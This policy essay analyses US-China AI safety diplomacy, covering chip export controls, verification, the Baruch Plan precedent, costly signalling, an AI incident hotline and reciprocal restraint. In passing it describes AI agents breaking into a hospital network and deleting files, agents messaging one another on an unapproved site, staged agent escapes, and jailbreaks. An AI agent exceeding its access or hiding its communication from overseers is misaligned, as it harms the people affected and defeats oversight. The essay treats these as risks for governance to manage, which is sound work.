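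American export controls are only part of the reason China is turning to domestic chips. Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, and Beijing limited H200 imports after Washington had approved them. The controls gave Chinese companies an urgent reason to buy from Huawei, but lifting the controls now would probably not bring many of those companies back to American suppliers.

Some advocates of verification hope that chips could one day report their location or prove that nobody had used them for a forbidden training run. American officials could require Nvidia to build such features into the chips it exports, but they have no authority over Huawei's designs. The plan therefore becomes less useful as Chinese chips replace Nvidia's. If China eventually trained its best models entirely on its own chips, checks on American chips would miss those models.

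But China might never have accepted those checks. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor" that let outsiders control it. Nvidia said it did not. A Chinese official who suspects an ordinary American chip is unlikely to trust one designed to report on its user. If China makes its own chips, Washington may therefore lose a method of verification that was doubtful anyway. The two countries could still count each other's chips or inspect data centres, whoever made the hardware.

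### What could Washington do with the controls?

The simplest course is to discuss AI risks separately from chip controls, as the governments did in September. Officials can then discuss a runaway agent without first settling who may buy which chip. But neither government can guarantee that the subjects will stay separate. The Match Act, which the US Senate has added to its annual defence bill, would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more of the chipmaking equipment they sell to China. Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the Busan agreement, so Congress could provoke retaliation even if Bessent and He wanted to protect the AI talks. Separate talks also do not address incidents on smuggled or unlicensed chips.

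Washington could also relax the controls in exchange for safety commitments. It might, for example, license more computing power for Chinese companies if Beijing stopped them from releasing models with expert virology skills. In the worked example, each state is 5 better off when both guard their models than when neither does, so Washington could give up an advantage worth almost 5 and still gain. But it would be making a concession to secure something that already benefits China, and Beijing would have a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

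Supplying chips in advance would not solve the problem of trust either. China would keep the chips whether or not it then guarded its models, and they could keep working for years after it broke its promise. Access to a foreign data centre is easier to withdraw. If Beijing expected Washington to cut off rented computing power after a violation, it would have a continuing reason to comply. But Beijing might refuse to let its best companies depend on computing power that Washington could withdraw.

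American officials could also make access to chips depend on verification. A Chinese company with excellent safeguards faces the same restrictions as one with none, because the controls depend on where a company is headquartered. BIS could favour applications from companies that let outsiders check how they use the chips. The H200 licences already require laboratory tests and customer screening, but these are meant to keep chips from unauthorised users, not to show whether a model is safe. Under the proposal discussed earlier, any country could buy large numbers of advanced chips once it accepted common safety rules.

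Data centres in third countries would be a natural place to start. The operator, rather than the Chinese customer, could keep records of large training runs, and the host government could inspect them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could use such records to find the projects worth asking about, though the records would not show whether a model was dangerous.

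Beijing's most obvious objection is that only Chinese companies would face the checks. If OpenAI and Anthropic could train without inspection, the arrangement would look like another American control, however useful it was for safety. Applying the same checks to American laboratories would answer that objection, but Washington would have to accept limits it has so far refused to impose on them. And a Chinese company that passed every inspection in Malaysia could still train its most dangerous model at home on Huawei chips.

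## How can either side tell a safety proposal from a bid for advantage?

A ban on releasing models with expert virology skills could be worded the same way whether the people proposing it feared an epidemic or wanted to hurt Chinese companies that depend on open release. Most limits on AI burden one side more than the other, so officials can usually find a selfish motive in a rival's proposal, and sometimes they are right. They will reject proposals that would have protected them if they always assume such a motive, but may give up an advantage for nothing in return if they never do.

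### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed that no country should have them. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted to rely on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. President Harry Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations, and Baruch toughened the terms.

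In his speech on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, inspect the rest and keep track of the world's uranium. Countries that broke the rules would be punished swiftly, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

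The order of these steps gave Moscow good reason for suspicion. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to the authority while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, Washington would have known where the Soviet facilities were, and the Soviet bomb programme would have lost time. Even if the plan had succeeded, American scientists would still have known how to make the weapon. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account that favours Moscow, notes that the authority would also have made decisions by majority vote, and that most of the countries voting sided with the United States.

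The Soviet counter-proposal favored the Soviet Union just as much. On 19 June the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention requiring countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months (Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021)). Only the United States had any, and it would have lost them before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

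Each government thus wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and neither gave way over the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan on 31 December.

Moscow was right that the plan protected the American monopoly for as long as possible, but that doesn't prove the offer was insincere. American officials also had a defensive reason for giving up the bomb last. They were rapidly bringing their soldiers home and saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat, according to a history published by the US Energy Department.

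A fairer version of the Baruch Plan might also have failed. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons from the episode for governing other technologies, concludes that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". Some people may support a plan because they expect the other side to refuse it.

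### What Beijing suspects

Some Chinese commentators see American AI safety proposals much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. The two conditions for AI talks mentioned earlier appeared on 30 August 2026 in a long attack on Anthropic by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Chinese officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

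The first condition was to separate real security threats from technological competition, and the writers said the line "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties". The second was that American rules must first work on American companies. The writers asked why China should restrict its models and disclose their risks before Washington had investigated companies such as Anthropic and had them audited by outsiders. They described American "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order designed partly by American companies, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*.

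The first condition would be useful to both sides, although it also lets Beijing object to discussing any danger it would rather avoid. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest meeting it by limiting the talks to technical risks, such as hacking and help with weapons, and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would avoid the subjects that arouse the most suspicion, but it would also exclude the release of dangerous open-weight models.

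The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already mostly met the second condition, partly because state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. That is too generous, because the ban on foreign users of Mythos and Fable is poor evidence of stricter safety rules at home, and Chinese officials cannot check what an unpublished review framework requires.

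American companies have a commercial motive to want restrictions on Chinese rivals. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models' share of use by American companies rose from about 11% before February to more than 30% in some weeks, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. These models cost roughly 60–90% less than the best American ones. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch models, but the figures show why an American company might welcome a ban for reasons other than safety. In May, Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese government newspaper, alleged such a motive behind an Anthropic policy paper, calling the paper "more like a public relations or lobbying document" than independent research.

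On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that gave Beijing further grounds for suspicion. He called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and wanted the United States to prevent one by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the objection more calmly, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

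Chinese officials also have a security reason for distrusting Anthropic. Perfil reports that they increasingly fear somebody will use its Mythos model against China, and question why the company denies China access for ordinary purposes. An American might answer that limiting access is a safety measure, but a Chinese official may see it as a way to ensure that only the United States has the weapon.

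### What Washington suspects

American officials have similar doubts about China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It grew from 29 members to 38 within about a month of its founding in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Xi had promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. *What is WAICO?*, in Financial Express, reports that analysts told Reuters China wanted to make rules as well as sell technology.

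In August the State Department drafted a letter to 35 partner countries and regions, warning them not to join both Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and rival bodies with conflicting expectations. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An American official said a country could not easily be a trusted partner in one group while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision for AI. Yet Pax Silica deals with minerals, chips and infrastructure, while the Chinese organisation deals with standards, training and regulation, and Kazakhstan had joined both.

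China's support for the United Nations meets the same suspicion. In July, Beijing presented a position paper at a UN meeting on digital security, arguing that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose how they develop technology. Kratsios had already said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He was objecting to bureaucracy and central control in general and did not name China, so he would probably have opposed global governance whoever proposed it.

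Other Americans suspect that Beijing would accept common rules and then apply them unevenly. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China benefits from treaties that other countries enforce in their courts while it protects its own market. NIPP thinks Beijing also seeks "as much asymmetry as possible" in favour of Chinese companies in technology. Beijing has used security warnings against an American product too. Its industry ministry alleged that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent information about users to remote servers without their consent, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026). Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, as Tsinghua CISS reports. The complaint may be justified, but the ban also helps Chinese competitors.

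Americans are most suspicious of proposals to slow down, because a slowdown would help whichever country is behind. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind and keep working through a six-month American pause, they could catch up. On 13 September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Even Americans who favour cooperation want some of the influence they suspect Beijing of seeking. In his interview with Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan said that the rules for AI should reflect American interests and that the United States should prevent China from setting them alone (Hass and Chan). His proposals for preventing misuse can still be sincere, because governments often want to reduce a danger and gain influence at the same time.

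### The same proposal from a different author

People may also dislike a proposal simply because a rival made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues stopped pedestrians in California and described a plan for nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons, then eliminate the rest, along with their short-range ones, over about 15 years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed the plan, but the interviewers told only some people this. They told others that it came from President Ronald Reagan or from unnamed strategy analysts. The researchers counted only people who said they had not heard of the plan.

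| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides equally |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

The plan lost 36 percentage points when it was attributed to Gorbachev instead of the analysts, and gained only ten when it was attributed to Reagan. Most of the difference between the two leaders therefore came from distrust of the rival rather than loyalty to the president.

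Some of this distrust was reasonable. Few pedestrians could judge the military balance for themselves, and Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something he thought would harm his own country. But people can make the same inference when it is plainly wrong. In a later experiment by Ifat Maoz, Ross and others, Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace proposal when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. AI officials have more expertise than pedestrians and may be less easily influenced by an author's name, but they also have more practice looking for traps.

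Chinese readers do not always reject an American argument because of who made it. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Chinese coverage of an earlier Amodei essay called him "gentle and elegant", although he supports chip controls and regards the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. This shows that Chinese readers can be sympathetic to his warnings, but not that Beijing would accept a policy from him. The experiment suggests that the two governments might judge a proposal more fairly if it came from a neutral country or a joint group of experts.

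### What would a deceiver refuse to do?

A government that plans to cheat can promise restraint as easily as an honest one, so neither side can judge the other's motives from promises alone. Theorists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be unlikely to take. In a 1997 article on how states make their intentions believable, James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example to move troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it later breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning.

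Fearon mainly explained how states make threats credible. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance, in which a state tries to show that it would rather cooperate than exploit its rival. His main example is the end of the Cold War. In a 1987 treaty Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been unlikely to do either. Kydd argues that such steps reassured Western governments when speeches had not.

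A sacrifice is evidence of good faith only if a sincere government would be more willing to make it than an opportunist. Suppose, in the worked example from earlier, that a competitive lead is worth 1 to a sincere government and 8 to an opportunist. If either can persuade its rival to guard its models, the sincere government will guard its own too and end up 5 better off than if neither side did. The opportunist will leave its own models unguarded and end up 8 better off. The opportunist therefore gains more from being believed, and if each had to give up 6 to be believed, only the opportunist would do so.

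Asking a government to give up part of its lead works better. If it must first give up twice as much of a lead as it could win by cheating, a sincere government might lose 2 and gain 5, so it would accept. An opportunist might lose 16 to gain 8, so it would refuse. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a large safety budget is weak evidence of a government's intentions and that delaying its best model is stronger evidence.

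A signal that requires sacrifice can still mislead. An American president may sincerely accept a limit that his successor removes. A rival may also dismiss the gesture, as Washington might if Beijing delayed a model that was not ready for release anyway. A government that sincerely fears AI may refuse to give up any of its lead because it also fears what its rival would do with the advantage.

### Four practical tests

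These ideas suggest four questions that officials could ask about a proposal:

1. Does it bind its author first, or at least at the same time as the rival?
2. What would it cost the author, especially in competitive advantage?
3. Can the other side check that the author is complying?
4. Would the author still want it if the two countries' positions were reversed?

The Baruch Plan would do badly on the first and fourth. The United States would have given up its bombs last, and American officials would hardly have opened their laboratories if Moscow alone had had the bomb. The plan would do better on the second and third, since the United States would eventually have lost its monopoly and inspections would have covered American plants as well as Soviet ones.

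Amodei's essay is an American example, though he speaks for a company and not the government. It makes two proposals, which give different results. The first is to slow development under outside supervision. Anthropic promised, without waiting for anyone else, to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the promise, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The proposal therefore binds Amodei's own company first. Anthropic would lose sales and some of its lead in a real slowdown. The evaluators could watch what it did, though Chinese officials would have to trust them. Amodei might well want such a slowdown even more if China were ahead.

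His second proposal, to keep advanced chips from China, fails most of the tests. It binds only China and costs Anthropic little, since Nvidia loses the sales. Outsiders can check it to some extent by looking for smuggled chips. But no American would want it if the countries were reversed, because Amodei says its purpose is to keep the United States ahead. It could still be good policy if he is right about the danger of a Chinese lead, but Beijing cannot treat it as evidence of a common purpose.

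The World AI Cooperation Organization is also weak evidence that China is concerned about safety. Reports of its founding describe no new limits on Chinese laboratories. Beijing will pay for courses and seminars, but it gains influence in return. Other countries can count the people trained, but they could not infer from that whether Chinese models had become safer. China now argues that no single country should monopolise AI, a principle that suits a country trying to catch up. Its attitude might change if it took the lead, and the export controls it proposed in October on its own largest models suggest that its attitude is already changing. None of this makes the organisation harmful, and many of its members may simply want the training.

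Yuyuantantian's suggestion of joint testing for seriously harmful capabilities would do better. Both countries' models would go through the same tests, so neither country would have to move first, and each could see the results. Beijing would also have something to lose, because CAISI's tests have found weaker safeguards in several Chinese models than in American ones. But the account published this idea alongside the demand that Washington first prove its rules work on American companies. If Beijing insists on that proof before any testing begins, the two governments will be arguing about who goes first, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

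The tests matter most when a proposal is expensive and hard to check. A true warning about a runaway AI agent is useful to the country that receives it, whatever the sender's motives. A proposal made for selfish reasons can also be worth accepting if it would make both countries safer and each could verify that the other was complying. For example, Washington might want a ban on releasing models with expert virology skills partly to help OpenAI and Anthropic, but Beijing could still decide that the protection was worth more than the lost sales.

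## What could the two do together without strengthening a rival?

When American and Chinese engineers work together on safety, each side may learn something that helps it compete, even if both are sincere. Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out where this danger is smallest, considering only technical work such as research, testing and standards.

Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both safer and more useful. A leading country may also worry about helping its rival catch up. Cooperation can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers who want to estimate whether an AI system could shut down a power grid need to know the grid's weak points. A partner with bad intentions could also misuse its access, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in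 shared software.

The paper looks for these risks in four kinds of work.

| Area | Example | Main risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Checking only agreed claims, and developing the tools in public |
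| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the rules to suit its own companies | Specifying results rather than methods |
| Infrastructure | A shared cluster of chips for safety research | A partner uses the chips to build more capable AI | Sharing only general testing software |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability also help to improve it | Choosing less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

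Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and shared protocols to be the least risky areas for cooperation. Verification starts from a claim that one side has already made, so the other side only has to confirm or refute it. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Both sides are also more likely to trust tools they have worked on together. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, which helped the two governments agree on how to check a treaty limiting the size of such tests.

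Protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. For example, a rule that models must not help anyone make a virus more contagious does not explain how to make one more contagious.

These are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them by running joint projects and measuring what leaked. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese experts might rank the risks differently. The paper also leaves the benefits of each area for later research, and a project can be safe to share because it achieves very little. Verification has this problem at present, because mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended do not yet work for large language models, and methods for checking how somebody has used a chip are at an early stage.

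### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States once shared a nuclear safety idea with the Soviet Union because it wanted the Soviets to use it. The idea was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, some of which were loaded on allied aircraft with very few American guards.

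Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that the United States shared "basic designs" for its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. The best-known disclosure was much more general than a blueprint. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech on arms control in December 1962. Early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could design their own once they knew the principle, and the Americans could explain it without revealing how their warheads worked. It is uncertain how much this changed Soviet practice, because Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control.

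Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to the weapon's design, which made them harder to share. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but decided not to give it PALs. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also tried this kind of exchange from 1994, sharing techniques for guarding and tracking nuclear material. The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Spying elsewhere can therefore make harmless cooperation politically impossible.

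The closest AI equivalent would be a safeguard that one laboratory could describe in a few pages and another could build for itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI could tell Chinese developers which warning signs its staff had missed, such as agents leaving messages for one another on an unapproved site. A Chinese laboratory could then write its own alarm rather than install American code, which might contain a backdoor.

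The comparison is imperfect because a PAL did not make a bomb more powerful, whereas a good alarm has commercial value. A company that can supervise its agents better can safely give them more work. Publishing the alarm's exact settings would also help attackers avoid it. As with PALs, sharing the general principle would be much safer than sharing the finished system.

### How an incident channel might work

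The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a shared protocol, but neither government has published rules for it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough at Shenzhen.

A hypothetical case shows what the rules would have to settle. Suppose an American company's AI agent, while collecting data on medical costs, breaks into the network of a hospital in Nanjing and deletes files it mistakes for duplicates. The hospital loses its patient records and has to turn ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the intruder to rented servers in Virginia.

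The American government cannot warn Beijing until it knows what has happened. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that some of the recent break-ins became known only because the companies chose to report them. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the report goes to a state office, and even 24 hours would be too slow for the hospital in Nanjing. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so Beijing would probably hear from the hospital before Washington heard from the company.

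American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country would be a likely trigger, whereas Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a broader possibility in which each side would also report rogue AI it detected anywhere in the world.

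The Nanjing case would eventually pass any of these tests. In the first hour, though, the company might know only that its agent had entered the wrong network, and a rule that required proof of harm would delay the warning. If a rule covered every unauthorised login, the warning could be lost among reports of minor cases, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The two governments could instead send immediate warnings about any intrusion into a hospital, power grid, bank or military network, and list the minor cases monthly.

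Somebody in Beijing has to answer at any hour, understand the message and have the authority to act on it. Triolo suggests giving this job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. CAISI might do it in Washington. Its nearest Chinese equivalent has experts but no power over companies, so China's national computer emergency centre might be a better choice.

News of an intrusion into nuclear command systems would have to go straight to the two leaders. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 American nuclear policy review suggests the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* say the leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible.

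The first message about Nanjing could be short. It should say when the intrusion happened, which network was affected, how to block the agent, whether the agent is still running and whether the American government was involved. American officials would not yet know why the agent broke in, and the form should let them admit that. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to explain that an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

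A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by an AI agent was not deliberate. A full record of the agent's commands would help, because the hospital could compare it with its own logs, but it would not prove who had given the agent its instructions. Reporting the break-in before anyone complained might be more persuasive, since a government that was spying would be unlikely to do that.

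The software flaw the agent had used would be the hardest thing to share. The hospital needs to know about it, but a hacker working for the Chinese state could exploit it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required software makers to tell the government about newly discovered flaws within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit from this. The first message could therefore identify only the service the hospital should switch off, and a fuller explanation could follow once the software's maker had released a fix. Neither side would need to send model weights or training methods. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could promise to use what they receive only to deal with the incident, though neither could fully check that the other had kept its promise.

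### The record of existing hotlines

The United States and China have had a direct telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither has been reliable in a crisis. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room a couple of times. Chinese commanders did not return American calls after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. BOL News reports that experts still doubt how well the military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis.

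One reason is that Chinese officers usually cannot speak for their government before party leaders have agreed on a position. Some Chinese officials also argue that crisis hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast and so encourage them to take risks. Beijing may refuse a call simply to show its anger.

There have been some successes. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. These calls are a fairly close parallel to the Nanjing case, because an American official was trying to correct a dangerous misunderstanding.

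Al-Sayed considers a different model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices that arms control agreements require, mostly in a set format. In 2013 the two governments extended the system to serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Her main reservation is that the centres were designed for governments to report on their own actions, whereas private companies run most advanced AI. She thinks the model would be pointless for AI unless governments also regulated those companies.

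Routine messages also give both staffs practice and reveal faults in the equipment before an emergency. The United States and China have no large arms control treaty to generate such messages, but exchanging a monthly list of minor AI incidents could serve the same purpose. Putting civilians in charge might also help, since Beijing has often cut military contacts first.

In many of the failed calls, Washington wanted to talk and Beijing did not. If an American agent disabled a hospital in Nanjing, Beijing would have a strong reason to pick up because it would want information. If a Chinese agent disabled a hospital in Ohio, Chinese officials might be slower to answer, because they would have to admit fault before they knew what their leaders wanted them to say.

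### Attackers, guardrails and tests

The two governments may not be ready for much more than a communication channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. Further measures therefore need to bring a clear benefit and leak little information. In the worked example, cutting the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 1 to each state. A government should turn down an exchange that achieves this if it expects the leaked information to harm it by more than 1.

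Sharing information about attackers could be valuable but would also reveal the most. In the Brookings collection, Chan suggests sharing patterns of behaviour, examples of prompts and outputs, and the names of suspects. A person planning a biological attack might ask an American model about one step and a Chinese model about the next, so that neither company saw enough to become alarmed. But a prompt that got past a model's safeguards is a working jailbreak, and the model's answer may contain dangerous instructions. A company that explained how it had caught someone would also help others avoid detection.

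Sharing names is also politically risky, since Beijing might describe exiled activists as terrorists. The two countries could start by sharing brief descriptions of new ways to misuse AI in biology and chemistry, without names or full transcripts. Police could then exchange names in particular cases, as they did with two drug suspects in May.

Common guardrails would reveal much less to a rival. In Qi Haotian's version, the two countries would adopt similar limits in parallel on how their AI models answer chemical and biological questions. Neither would need internal access to the other's models, and each could test the other's released versions from outside. The rules would have to be fairly general, because an attacker could learn from a detailed list of forbidden biology questions which ones matter.

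Guardrails for hacking would be harder to write because attackers and defenders often need the same help. A security engineer and a criminal might both ask a model to find flaws in a hospital's software. The two governments could more easily agree that models should refuse to attack a named hospital or power company without its permission. Even then, each would probably keep unrestricted models for its own spies. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies tend to use international standards to advance their own interests. For example, Washington might propose a rule that no open-weight model could meet, and China would have good reason to object.

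Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The risk depends on what they share. Testers try to get the best performance from a model, and their techniques can also improve products. Telling models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A good test for a dangerous skill would also let anyone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. Joint tests might require access to unreleased models, which neither government is likely to allow.

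General testing software is safer to share. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, has already published its Inspect software, so the two governments could agree to use it without giving each other anything new. They could also compare how they test models in different languages, because each country's testers may miss jailbreaks written in the other's language, such as one in Chinese slang.

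Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in evaluating the systems that supervise AI than in evaluating the models. Evaluating those systems would also address the slow detection that made the Hugging Face attack worse. Laboratories in both countries could stage the same harmless escape by AI agents on their own computers and report only how long their staff took to notice it and shut the agents down.

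## Is reciprocal restraint or a formal agreement the better route?

Washington or Beijing could order its own laboratories to run such drills and hope the other would do the same. The two presidents could instead promise the drills in a joint statement, or the governments could sign a treaty that set a schedule and let inspectors watch.

Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, divide American and Russian arms control into treaties, joint statements and reciprocal restraint. A treaty creates a legal obligation, specifies what each side will do and usually provides for verification. A joint statement can be just as detailed, but it creates only a political obligation. Under reciprocal restraint, one government acts without a signed agreement, and the other responds because it expects to gain from doing so. Informal steps can lead to treaties. In 1963 Washington and Moscow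 made identical declarations against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which they turned into a treaty four years later.

### The case for leaving it unwritten

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that rivals can control arms without signing anything. A government can choose to hold back only as long as its rival does the same. Each side complies because it expects that if it stops, the other will too, and Schelling pointed out that treaties depend on the same expectation. He thought the superpowers already had such understandings, including keeping patrolling bombers behind recognisable lines and not jamming each other's military communications.

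Detailed terms also go out of date. Schelling gave the example of a satellite that both sides welcome because it can warn of an attack, but that a year later looks like a tool for choosing targets. A rule based on the size of an AI model could become outdated just as quickly.

But unwritten limits have to be simple. Schelling thought two enemies could tacitly agree to use no nuclear weapons at all, but probably not to use only small ones. "No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" is simple enough, but a limit on releasing models with expert virology skills would first require the two sides to agree on how to test for those skills.

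The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more active strategy, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). A government announces a series of conciliatory steps, invites its rival to respond in any way it likes, and continues for a while even if the rival doesn't respond. Each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Under tit-for-tat, a government takes one step and then copies whatever its rival does. A government can also say in advance what it wants in return, which Bunn and Holloway call conditional reciprocity.

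President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's work, announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. Two months later, the two governments signed a treaty banning such tests. Bunn and Holloway find that most successful cases of restraint were conditional in this way, and that private talks usually came first. They also cite studies in which GRIT worked better than tit-for-tat, because a single friendly step without a request rarely prompted the other side's bureaucracy to act.

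### The case for writing it down

Unwritten restraint fails if the other side does not understand it. Schelling acknowledged that governments speak "with many voices", through leaks, press conferences and speeches in the legislature. A treaty puts each side's promises in writing, so the parties can know what was promised even if they distrust each other's motives.

Negotiators also have to define their terms when they put an agreement in writing. Those who negotiated the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe spent most of their time on definitions and on how many weapons each side had. Bunn and Holloway consider this work extremely valuable for later agreements. A written package can also balance one side's losses against the other's. For instance, China might accept limits on open release if the United States accepted inspections of American laboratories.

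Treaties are slow, however. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve one, and a treaty on AI could easily take longer to negotiate and ratify than developers take to replace their best models. Treaties also do not always last. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after six years of accusing Russia of violating it.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

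In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington "under great political pressure", according to the National Security Archive. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The talks opened on 31 October, after the United States had set off a last-minute series of small explosions in Nevada, TIME reported.

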